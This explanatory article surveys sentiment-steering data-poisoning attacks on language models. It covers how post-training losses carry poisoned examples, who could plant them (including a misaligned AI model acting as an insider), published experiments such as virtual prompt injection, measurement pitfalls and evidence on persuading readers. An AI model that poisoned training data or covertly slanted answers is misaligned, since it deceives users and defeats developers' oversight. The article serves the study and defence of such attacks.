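# Steering a language model's sentiment toward named people, companies or topics through poisoned post-training data

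## How models are post-trained and how the data can be poisoned

Sentiment steering through data poisoning is an attack on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker adds or alters a small part of the data a developer uses to train a model. The trained model's answers are then favorable or unfavorable to a person, company or topic the attacker chose, and normal on other subjects. Someone who asks about a carmaker, for example, gets a fluent, relevant but biased answer, and usually has nothing to compare it with.

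A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text without really answering questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, and the attack poisons the data used at this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives an example of the difference. The raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was prompted with the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3, an assistant model, gave only his name and the dates of his two terms. Post-training uses far less text than the first phase and shapes much of a chatbot's tone and manner, so it is an obvious place to plant an opinion.

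### What each stage learns from an example

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning when the prompts are instructions. An example is a prompt x with a model answer y. Training raises the probability that the model, written π, assigns to that answer, by lowering this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so training pushes up the probability of every word in y. Developers normally leave the prompt x out of the loss, as Lambert explains, so the model learns from the answers. An attacker can therefore train the model to praise a company by adding a hundred glowing answers about it, whereas the questions alone would have little effect.

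The next stages use preference pairs: one prompt, two answers, and a mark on the better one. In the older method the developer trains a reward model on these pairs, usually a language model refitted to output a single score r(x, y). The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical account of comparisons, in which the chance that a judge prefers one item depends only on the gap between two scores. With y₊ for the preferred answer and y₋ for the rejected one, the loss is

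$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-)\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points it falls to 0.13, and if it trails by two it rises to 2.13. The correction is also larger in the last case, so a poisoned pair pulls hardest where it contradicts the reward model's current ranking. And because only the gap counts, the reward model never learns that praise is good in itself. It learns that praise beat whatever stood next to it, so the attacker has to supply something cooler for the praise to beat.

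The developer then trains the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The simplest version is best-of-N: sample N answers to a prompt, keep the top scorer, and fine-tune on it with the SFT loss above (Lambert treats this under the name of rejection sampling). The better-known version uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write its goal as the highest possible value of

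$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

or average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions lie, and β sets how much the drift costs.

A poisoned pair therefore affects the language model only indirectly in RLHF. It changes the reward model, which changes the scores given to answers that the language model itself has produced. If none of these sampled answers flatters the target, RLHF cannot reward flattery.

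Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the detour. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the score r with the amount by which training has raised an answer's probability above its value in a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. It can also fall when both become less likely and the rejected one drops further, which Lambert says happens often. A poisoned pair may therefore do more to make the cool answer less likely than to make the warm one more likely.

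### Poison, triggers and rates

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. Most attacks also have a trigger, the feature of a prompt that sets off the planted behaviour. In early work this was a token trigger, a fixed word or phrase, sometimes a meaningless one such as "cf". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these fixed strings from triggers based on meaning, such as whether a text discusses political issues. It also describes attacks that need no change to the prompt at deployment. Sentiment steering typically uses a topic trigger, meaning that the subject of the prompt sets off the behaviour. Users can therefore activate it by asking ordinary questions about that subject, without anyone adding a code word.

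Researchers measure the effect of the poison by comparing the poisoned model with a clean model, which is the same model trained in the same way but without the poisoned examples. Many models are polite about companies even without poisoning, so a flattering answer alone is weak evidence of poisoning.

The poison rate is the share of a training set that is poisoned, so interpreting it requires knowing which set is meant and how large it is. Sanderson and colleagues, who studied planted compliance with harmful requests, fine-tuned a model on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught it to refuse. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples was enough for the model to comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. Those 90 were 2% of the refusal examples but under 0.4% of the full set. Lambert mentions good instruction sets of about 10,000 examples from soon after ChatGPT's release,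 and estimates that around a million prompts are now enough for an excellent model. A 1% poison rate would mean 100 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 and 10,000 in a set of a million.

### Who could place the data

An attacker who publishes a dataset has the most control over the examples, because they can write the prompts, the answers and the preference labels. Developers use public datasets in bulk. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, note that one instruction-tuned model, FLAN-PaLM, drew on more than a thousand open datasets. They also note that a collection called Super-NaturalInstructions encourages anyone to submit, so an attacker can contribute poisoned examples without publishing a dataset. The publisher can't control what happens after the download. The developer decides what to mix in, what to filter out, which model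 to start from and which training stages follow. Later stages can remove some of the poison's effect, or add to it if they are poisoned too. Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), writing about programming assistants in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned saved models can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

A paid annotator who writes model answers controls the text that the SFT loss acts on, while one who compares two answers controls only one label per pair. Annotators normally don't pick the prompts, which limits how often they can write or judge answers about a given target. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues counted mentions in Alpaca, a public instruction set, and found the United Kingdom in 2.2% of the samples and turkeys (the bird) in 0.1%. Over 10,000 prompts with the same mix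 of topics, a dishonest annotator would see the United Kingdom about 220 times and turkeys about ten times. Models have also taken over much of this work. According to Lambert, most of the popular preference sets for DPO-style training are now synthetic, with a strong model rating other models' outputs. Whoever writes the rating model's instructions can influence the ratings of every pair, which no single annotator can do.

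Users control their prompts and, where the product has rating buttons, their ratings. OpenAI used customers' prompts in building InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A prompt alone usually gives an attacker little influence, because the loss is computed only on the answer, which somebody else supplies. Classification is an exception. Wan and colleagues built a version of their attack in which every label is correct and only the choice of inputs is malicious, so it would still work if the developer relabelled all the data. An open question about a politician has no such correct label, and the opinion is in the answer, which the user doesn't write. Ratings are more promising for an attacker, though a user can only rate what the model has already said, and other users' ratings count too.

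An insider faces fewer obstacles. Draganov and colleagues consider two kinds, an employee and a misaligned AI model that the laboratory uses to generate data or grade answers. Either can influence the training data or the rewards, and they assume that the attacker knows the laboratory's defences. The training run must still achieve its legitimate purpose, which in their experiments was to make answers shorter, and the model must keep its general ability. Neither the data nor the finished model can look odd to a colleague who checks.

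The developer can also slant the model, since it controls the data, the loss function and the release. Fendley and colleagues use "model poisoning" for attacks that tamper with the training procedure as well as, or instead of, the data. It is debatable whether "poisoning" is the right word when a company slants its own product, but the effect is the same for users and for any other company that downloads the model and builds on it. Governments would act through one of these positions, so they aren't listed separately.

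*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with frontier models, ranks systematic political bias as the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations would catch it fairly easily. This is plausible for the report's example, a general slant toward the Chinese Communist Party, but less convincing for a slant for or against one mid-sized company, which standard evaluations are unlikely to cover.

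### Has anyone done it?

Searches of the web and news coverage found no confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed model's post-training data to change its sentiment toward a chosen target. The related incidents they found were of other kinds.

The case closest in method is from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, which went into the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne rightly count this as a real attack on a model's integrity, but it planted a way past the safeguards rather than an opinion. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a crude real-world poisoning, but Tay dates from 2016, well before the training stages described above became standard.

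Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a technology journalist who published an invented ranking of reporters by skill at eating hot dogs, with himself on top. Within a day, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating it. The chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, since retraining is unlikely to have happened that quickly. A web search probably also explains why DuckDuckGo's AI search summary reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies, an episode described in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Changes to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, don't count as training-data poisoning either, because they don't change the trained model.

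The lack of documented cases of such poisoning is not very reassuring, because companies seldom publish their post-training data, and a model poisoned to slightly favor a brand would look much like one trained on many positive reviews of it.

### Experiments before 2023, and Wan et al.

The evidence comes from experiments. In one of the first, in 2020, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negatively whenever a text began with "Apple iPhone". Influencing generated text proved harder than changing a classifier's predictions. The model began to produce negative sentences only when the training data included at least 50 poisoned examples.

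A year later, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) named the idea in *Spinning Language Models* and explained its rationale more clearly. A task such as summarising has many acceptable outputs, so a model can choose a flattering one whenever a certain name comes up and still perform the task. They trained a summariser with feedback from a sentiment classifier, which was applied to its summaries whenever the article contained the trigger word "Bolshevik". The share of summaries that the classifier rated positive rose from 41% to 65% on articles with the trigger and stayed at 40% on articles without it. The standard score for overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2.

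The separation between text with and without the trigger was less clean in free text generation. The trigger raised the positive share from 48% to 94%, but text without the trigger became less positive than before, at 35%. To keep the effect narrow, the loss function pushed untriggered text toward the opposite sentiment, apparently too strongly.

All this meant the attacker had to control the training procedure. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose that route because poisoning only the data would have required favourable summaries about an arbitrary name, and in 2021 a person would have had to write them. They got round this by having an already spun model write the summaries, which they then added to a dataset. A good chatbot can now write such text on request, which made virtual prompt injection practical.

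In 2023, Wan and colleagues applied the attack to instruction tuning by changing only the training data. They trained models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of roughly 500 examples each. They put a total of 20 to 400 poisoned examples into five of these datasets. The poisoned examples contained a trigger phrase, which was "James Bond" in the main experiments. To test the models, they inserted the phrase into negative texts from thirteen classification tasks not used in training. The two larger models came to label nearly all of these texts as positive, while accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training set, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the smallest model.

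In the study's polarity tests, the poisoned models misjudged the sentiment of other people's sentences about James Bond. The tests didn't measure what the models themselves would say about him, so the study doesn't quite show that a hundred examples can change a model's opinion, although it is often cited as evidence of that.

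## What counts as steering sentiment and how it is measured

Sentiment steering is a change, relative to a clean model, in the attitude that a model's answers express toward a target. Over a set of n prompts, the size of the change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s\big(y_i^{\text{poisoned}}\big) - s\big(y_i^{\text{clean}}\big)\Big]$$

where the two y's are the models' answers to the same prompt and s scores the attitude toward the target. Researchers differ over which prompts to use and how to compute s, so their percentages are hard to compare.

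A model can have strong leanings before it is poisoned. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) reports that a clean model trained on Alpaca was negative in 35.5% of its answers about Donald Trump and in none of its answers about Joe Biden. When the researchers poisoned the model against Biden, the rate for him rose to 44.5%, while the rate for Trump barely changed, at 36.0%. A control model trained on the same added questions about Biden, but with ordinary answers, was negative about him 0.5% of the time, so the change came from the slant of the added answers rather than from extra training on the subject.

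A steered answer can be accurate. Asked about Biden's approach to gun violence, the model poisoned against him listed much the same proposals as the clean model, then added that many critics thought them insufficient. When a question raised OpenAI's controversies, the clean model described GPT-3 as an AI-controlled robot, which is false and unflattering but did not come from poisoning.

A model can also mention a target more often without becoming more positive or negative about it. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) poisoned preference pairs and measured mentions and tone separately. After two rounds of best-of-N training, one model poisoned against Planned Parenthood named the organisation in 77.1% of its top-ranked answers and was negative about it in 43.2%, so about a third of these answers named it without being negative.

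### The four measures

The most direct way to measure steering is to ask the model about the target. Yan and colleagues wrote 200 open-ended prompts per target with ChatGPT's help, then used ChatGPT as a judge model (a model that rates other models' answers) to score each answer's sentiment toward the target from -5 to +5. Scores above zero counted as positive and scores below zero as negative, and the researchers reported the share of answers that had the sentiment the attacker wanted. This share doesn't show how strong the opinion is. On gun violence, the clean model's answer scored +4 and the answer from a model poisoned in Biden's favour scored +5, so both count as positive. The clean model was already positive in 82.5% of its answers about Biden, so an attack in his favour could raise the share by at most 17.5 percentage points, however much more favourable the answers became.

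Baumgärtner and colleagues used held-out prompts from general datasets, most of which had nothing to do with the target. An answer counted if it named the target and Google's PaLM 2 judged the tone to be the one the attacker wanted. The resulting percentage depends on both how often the model names the target and how it talks about it. After three rounds of training, their model poisoned against Planned Parenthood named it in 99.8% of answers and was negative in 75.2%. Their model poisoned against Pfizer, on the same dataset, named the company in 0.8% of answers and was negative in 0.6%. Roughly three-quarters of the mentions were negative in both cases, yet by this measure the first attack appears very successful and the second a complete failure. A user who asked the second model directly about Pfizer might still get a hostile answer, and this measure wouldn't show it. The figures also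 describe the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked highest among several samples, whereas a chatbot's user normally gets a single sample.

A third measure is how often the model names the target as its favourite. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked each model 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favorite country" and searched the answers for the target's name. They also kept a wider count that accepted related names. A string search needs no judge, which removes one source of error, but the score counts only the model's first choice. A model could become much warmer toward Portugal and still name Japan every time, which would leave Portugal's score at zero.

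The last measure requires no generated answer at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, took short texts that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and swapped the names. They then checked which version the model found likelier:

$$\log \pi(\text{Boeing beats Airbus} \mid x) \;>\; \log \pi(\text{Airbus beats Boeing} \mid x)$$

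The test used 20 held-out texts for each pair of rivals. Neutral on this scale is about 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The poison was in pretraining data, but the test works on any model whose probabilities a researcher can read. It can detect a shift too small to alter what the model writes, so a clear result may make no difference to users.

### One answer, four results

Suppose an attacker wants to promote a fictional carmaker, Norvik, whose main rival is Halden. A user asks for advice on family cars, and the model replies, "The Norvik is comfortable and has a good safety record, but I would buy the Halden."

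| Measure | Result for Norvik | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of on-topic answers | Left out, or positive | The user didn't ask about Norvik, so the prompt wouldn't be in the test. If it were, a judge would probably give the answer a mildly positive score. |
| Share of all answers that name the target in the wanted tone | Success | The model brought up Norvik unasked and praised it. |
| Naming a favourite | Failure | A model with this preference would name Halden. |
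| Likelier of two rivals | Against Norvik | The model probably finds "I would buy the Halden over the Norvik" likelier than the same sentence with the names swapped. |

Nearly identical percentages in the literature can describe very different models. Yan and colleagues found that 44.5% of a model's answers to questions about Biden were negative. In *Phantom Transfer*, one poisoned version of GPT-4.1 scored 44% for the United Kingdom because it named the country as its favourite in 22 of 50 answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues' model attacked Planned Parenthood in 43.2% of its answers to general questions, which any user would notice within minutes. On Graf and colleagues' scale, 44% would be a slight lean toward the rival.

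Percentages are therefore comparable only if the measure, the prompts and the judge are the same. Even then, the comparison should use the change from the clean model, because starting points differ even within one study. Yan and colleagues' positive attacks raised the share of positive responses to 93.0% for Biden and 73.0% for abortion, but abortion started at 35.5%, so its gain was more than three times as large as Biden's.

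Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, found positive bias harder to plant than negative bias, while Baumgärtner and colleagues found the reverse. The choice of measure may also explain part of this apparent contradiction. If clean models already sound positive about most subjects, a test that asks about the target leaves little room for answers to become more positive. When the test instead counts mentions in unrelated answers, praise and criticism both start near zero. Das and colleagues also report average judge scores rather than shares of answers, so their figures can't be compared directly with the percentages above.

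### Hard cases

An answer can be critical and accurate without any steering. When asked about OpenAI's controversies, the clean model and the model poisoned against OpenAI both gave answers that ChatGPT scored at -3. The poisoned model's answer counts toward its share of negative answers, although the attack changed nothing in that answer. The model poisoned in OpenAI's favour also mentioned controversies, but then vouched for the company's responsible approach, and its answer scored +2. Only this last answer was steered, and that doesn't depend on whether the criticism was deserved.

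Selective omission is harder to catch, unless what remains is plainly one-sided. When Yan and colleagues asked about abortion through telehealth services, the clean model listed benefits such as lower cost and fewer unsafe procedures, and the model poisoned against abortion listed only risks. ChatGPT scored the answers +3 and -3. But suppose Norvik had recalled a million cars over faulty brakes, and a poisoned model described the braking system in dry technical terms without mentioning the recall. A judge given only this answer would probably score it 0. The omission should still count as steering if the clean model usually mentions the recall, since leaving it out makes Norvik look better. To detect it, researchers would have to compare the facts in the two models' answers, which none of the four measures does.

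Some questions largely determine the tone of the answer. For example, a request for Biden's key achievements will tend to get a favourable answer, while a question about which president he served under needs only a name. Yan and colleagues think such prompts explain why their attack levelled off. They have good evidence, since OpenAI's text-davinci-003 reached only 44.0% on the same Biden questions when explicitly instructed to be subtly negative. The poisoned model's 44.5% is therefore about the highest score this test allows, and the same model would score lower on a test with more questions about achievements.

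A poisoned model may also just repeat the target's name, whether asked for its favourite or its least favourite. Draganov and colleagues checked for this by asking both questions. After training on data meant to promote Catholicism, one version of GPT-4.1 named it as its favourite religion in 96% of answers and its least favourite in 10%. The clean model didn't name it in answer to either question. Two equally high figures would suggest that training had only made the model more likely to say the name. A gap this wide mostly reflects attitude, perhaps with a little repetition. Asking for the least favourite can also reveal a change that asking for the favourite understates. A clean GPT-4.1 named Stalin as its least favourite leader in 36% of answers. After pro-Stalin poisoning, that fell to zero, but the model named him as its favourite in only 16%.

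### How reliable the judges are

Baumgärtner and colleagues labelled 480 of their models' answers by hand, and PaLM 2's labels matched theirs on 90.2%. For models poisoned to be positive, agreement was 93.3% on one dataset and 95.8% on the other. For models poisoned to be negative, it was 91.7% on one and only 80.0% on the other, a set of assistant conversations called HH-RLHF. Each of these four figures is based on 120 answers, so the 80.0% has a margin of error of about seven points. The 75.2% for Planned Parenthood comes from the group with 80.0% agreement.

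Errors of this kind don't necessarily exaggerate an attack. If a judge recognises a share a of the negative answers and a share b of the others, and does so equally well for both models, then

$$\text{measured change} = (a + b - 1) \times \text{true change}$$

If a judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, a true rise of 50 points shows up as 40, and at 80% accuracy it shows up as 30. The assumption of equal accuracy is doubtful, though, because a poisoned model's bias may be subtler than the open criticism a clean model sometimes produces. For example, ChatGPT scored one answer from the model poisoned against Biden as neutral, although it said that foreign policy presented his administration with a "daunting task". False alarms can't explain the 44.5% in that experiment, because ChatGPT found no negative answers among the clean model's 200 about Biden.

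ChatGPT may be biased when it judges answers about OpenAI, the company that makes it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tests whether models favour themselves over rivals, including when ChatGPT is told in its instructions that it is Google's Gemini. A constant bias toward OpenAI would largely cancel out when the same judge scores the clean and the poisoned model, but it would distort a comparison between OpenAI and another target.

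### Whether readers change their minds

All four measures assess only the model's output. Yan and colleagues read some of their poisoned answers and found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources, but they didn't test whether it persuaded anyone. Baumgärtner and colleagues leave that question to future work. The available evidence on persuasion comes from experiments with models or algorithms that were biased for other reasons, usually because the researchers had instructed them to be. The origin of a slant shouldn't change how it affects readers, but the amount might, since a poisoned model may slant only some of its answers.

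The largest of these studies, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science Advances*, March 2026), included two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants. Participants wrote about a contested issue, such as the death penalty or voting rights for felons, while an AI assistant offered completions that leaned one way. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved toward the assistant's position, and most hadn't noticed the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggestions.

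That is a sizeable effect for a short writing task, but it may not carry over to someone who reads a chatbot's answer, which is closer to a prewritten argument. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions shifted attitudes more than prewritten arguments did. The researchers think this is because participants were in effect writing the biased view themselves.

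Fewer experiments measure decisions. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing, cites 2025 work by Fisher and colleagues in which politically biased language models shifted participants' opinions and how they allocated resources. It also describes an earlier German-language experiment that found no gender bias in what students wrote with an AI assistant, whose own suggestions had shown no measurable bias to pass on.

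*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used a biased algorithm that was not a language model. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw the algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of trials where the algorithm disagreed with them and in 0.3% where it agreed. Interacting with the algorithm also made people's own judgements more biased. These results show that people were willing to defer to a machine on a hard perceptual task, which is quite different from changing their opinion of a politician.

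Warnings have had mixed results. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before or after the task, and Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that neither reduced the shift. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a warning can help. In this preregistered experiment, ChatGPT spent three rounds of conversation trying to talk each of 2,144 Americans out of an economic view that most economists reject. Some had first read that its training data leaned toward the party they opposed, and ChatGPT persuaded them less. ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful, so the warning made an honest argument less persuasive. The warning also told people which way the model supposedly leaned, which a general caution about bias would not. A company that unknowingly deployed a poisoned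 model couldn't give its users that kind of warning, because it wouldn't know the target.

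## The subject of a question as the trigger

Yan and colleagues called their attack virtual prompt injection. Ordinary prompt injection slips an instruction into the text that a model reads. In the virtual kind the text contains no such instruction, but training has made the model answer as if it did. The attacker chooses a set of prompts X, such as all prompts about one politician, and an instruction p. The poisoned model M should then behave like this:

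$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{an answer to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X \\ \text{an answer to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where x ⊕ p is the prompt with the instruction attached. Nobody can list every possible question about a politician, so the attacker defines X with a short description such as "discussing Joe Biden". That is convenient, but it leaves the edges of the set vague.

### What the model has to infer

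Suppose a user types "Analyze Joe Biden's health care plan." A model poisoned with the instruction "Describe Joe Biden negatively" should reply as if the user had also typed that instruction. The reply must still analyze the health care plan, and the user sees only their own question and a rather critical answer.

To produce training examples, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions about Biden. They then had text-davinci-003 answer them with a milder instruction to use a subtly more negative tone where appropriate. The finished examples paired each question with its slanted answer but left out the instruction, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples.

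A model trained on the poisoned data has to learn both a slant and its scope. The slant is easier to learn, because the loss directly raises the probability of critical wording after questions about Biden. The scope is harder, because a few hundred critical answers about Biden fit a rule about Democrats, presidents or politicians as well as they fit a rule about Biden. Only the normal answers on other subjects in the rest of the training set can narrow it down. Alpaca, the instruction set used in the experiment, had just seven examples that mentioned Biden, so it contained very little that could contradict the poisoned examples.

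### The Biden experiment

Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of the 52,000 examples (1%) in Alpaca's instruction-tuning set with poisoned ones. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on this data and gave it their 200 test questions about Biden, none worded too similarly to a training question. Besides the sentiment scores, they had GPT-4 rate the quality of the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Negative answers about Biden | Rated quality |
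|---|---|---|
| Clean Alpaca | 0.0% | 7.3 |
| Clean Alpaca, openly told to be negative | 11.0% | 6.8 |
| Alpaca with added normal answers about Biden | 0.5% | 7.1 |
| Alpaca poisoned by the AutoPoison method | 10.5% | 6.7 |
| Alpaca poisoned by virtual prompt injection | 44.5% | 5.3 |
| text-davinci-003, openly told to be negative | 44.0% | 5.7 |

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced AutoPoison, which adds an instruction to ordinary prompts from an existing dataset, collects a model's answers and then removes the instruction. The method was meant for attacks that work whatever the user asks, such as promoting a brand or refusing requests. Yan and colleagues tested it with the same instruction about Biden, the same answering model (text-davinci-003) and the same number of examples as their own attack, so only the questions differed. They drew AutoPoison's 520 questions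 at random from Alpaca, which has seven mentions of Biden in 52,000 examples. Such a draw contains 0.07 mentions on average, so the AutoPoison model almost certainly saw no poisoned question about him. It still gave 21 negative answers. Putting the slant in answers to questions about the target made the attack about four times as effective. The comparison is not a fair test of AutoPoison in general, because most of the random questions gave text-davinci-003 no reason to mention Biden.

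The comparison with open instruction tests whether poisoning achieves anything that a sentence in the prompt would not. When clean Alpaca was told to be subtly negative, it did so in 22 answers (11.0%). The same instruction got 44.0% from text-davinci-003, so the clean model's low rate largely reflects how badly Alpaca followed instructions. The poisoned model needed no instruction because it had learned from text-davinci-003's slanted answers, and it slanted about as often, at 44.5%. The gap between the poisoned and clean models would probably shrink with a current assistant, which would follow the open instruction much better.

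Yan and colleagues found the same pattern when they used their method for a harmless purpose, making a model think step by step on reasoning problems. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 5.5% to 15.5% when the instruction was planted through training data, but only to 8.6% when it was written in the prompt.

GPT-4's average quality rating for the poisoned model's answers fell from 7.3 to 5.3 on questions about Biden, but only from 5.1 to 5.0 on 218 general instructions. Yan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lowered its ratings because of the bias itself. The results for text-davinci-003, which was not poisoned, support this conclusion, since its rating on the Biden questions fell by a similar 2.1 points when it was openly told to be negative.

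A two-point drop is large, though, given that fewer than half of the answers were negative. If the negative answers accounted for the whole drop, each would have scored about 4.5 points lower on average. Yet the researchers' example of a critical answer, on gun violence, scored 7, only one point below the clean model's. Either the typical negative answer was much cruder than this example, or the poison also made the neutral and positive answers worse. The ratings suggest that the model was often less subtle than the instruction required.

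### Topic triggers, token triggers and no trigger

Fendley and colleagues offer a compact way to state how a topic trigger differs from a token trigger. They write the poisoning of an example as

$$(x, y) \rightarrow (T(x), L(y))$$

where T changes the prompt and L changes the answer. For a token trigger, T inserts the code word. For a topic trigger, T(x) = x: the attacker selects prompts by what they are about and changes only the answers. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger.

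An attacker who uses a rare code word as the trigger can decide when to use it, and testers who don't know the word are unlikely to hit on it by accident. Some attacks go further and require several code words at once. However, somebody has to get the word into a prompt. A topic trigger affects everyone who asks about the subject, with no further effort, but the attacker can't switch it off or hide it from a tester who asks about the same subject.

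Poisoning designed to affect every prompt, which was AutoPoison's original purpose, reaches still more people. It suits an attacker who wants a brand mentioned as often as possible. It is an inefficient way to change opinions about one politician, since most prompts give the model no natural reason to mention that person. A developer who reads a random sample of answers might also notice the politician appearing in unrelated ones.

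The fixed words in a trigger needn't be rare. Wan and colleagues used "James Bond", which turns up in ordinary conversation, as a politician's name would. A trigger is a token trigger if the model reacts to the string, whatever the prompt is about.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, lists virtual prompt injection as an attack with a topic trigger, but the trigger in its experiments was the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI", placed in front of general instructions from Alpaca. A request for a recipe would therefore have counted as triggered if it carried the phrase, while a question about OpenAI without the phrase would not. Li and colleagues report that this version steered sentiment in 14% of triggered answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 82% from the 13-billion-parameter one. Because these results are for a token trigger,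 they do not replicate the Biden experiment. Das and colleagues compared the two kinds of trigger directly and found topic triggers generally better at planting negative opinions.

### Do ordinary users set it off without knowing?

Yan and colleagues consider their attack especially harmful because of whom it affects. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, needs a user who wants to misuse the model. Indirect prompt injection needs someone to hide an instruction in text that the model will read, such as a web page. Virtual prompt injection needs neither, and its victims are people with honest questions. The argument has four premises:

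1. People ask about the target in the normal course of using a chatbot.
2. The slant appears without anyone altering their prompts.
3. It appears for questions as people really phrase them, and not only for questions like the poisoned examples.
4. The answers don't reveal that anything is wrong.

Plenty of people ask chatbots about a US president, but if the target is a small firm, very few may ask about it. Those few could be customers or investors, though, and they might be the only people the attacker wants to influence.

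The best-supported premise is that nobody has to alter the prompt, since the 200 test questions contained no added instruction or code word. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov set the same requirement for propaganda in 2021, arguing that a slanted summariser is useful only if it also works on articles the attacker did not write. Yan and colleagues add that a developer who wanted to slant its own product might prefer this attack to a hidden instruction in the system prompt. Users can sometimes extract a system prompt, and a reviewer can find one in the logs, but a planted opinion appears in neither the prompt nor the logs.

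There is less evidence on phrasing. The test questions were worded differently from the training questions, so the model had learned more than a list of sentences. But ChatGPT wrote both sets under the same guidelines, which asked for varied, open-ended tasks in English with enough context to answer. Real users make typos, ask incomplete questions, paste in articles or return to a subject ten messages later. The experiment shows that the slant carries over to new, well-formed questions. It would be surprising if it vanished on messier ones, but the 44.5% figure could easily be much higher or lower.

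The claim that users won't notice is the weakest. It rests on the researchers' own reading of some answers, and the two-point drop in rated quality is some evidence against it. A single user probably won't notice anything wrong with one critical paragraph about a politician, but users as a group are harder to fool. Anyone who asks about the topic can set off the trigger by accident, including the target's own staff, and a company that monitors what chatbots say about it will ask the questions that bring out the slant. It would then have to show that the criticism came from poisoning rather than ordinary bad press, which is difficult without a clean model for comparison. If the slant is favourable, the target has no reason to complain, so its competitors would have to notice.

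The argument is right that ordinary users set off the slant with no help from the attacker. Its claim that they do so unknowingly is plausible for a single answer but doubtful for a widely used product over many months.

### Is "backdoor" the right word?

Yan and colleagues put "backdooring" in their title and then qualified it in a footnote. Strictly speaking, they write, the attack belongs to targeted poisoning, and they use "backdoor" loosely because the attacker defines a trigger scenario. The strict terms come from a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, which deals mostly with image classifiers. It divides poisoning attacks into three groups:

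- Indiscriminate poisoning raises a model's error rate in general.
- Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify particular test inputs, which the attacker leaves untouched.
- Backdoor poisoning requires the attacker to put a trigger into the training data and then again into the test input.

A question about Biden that a user typed unprompted doesn't meet the last condition, so by these definitions the attack isn't a backdoor.

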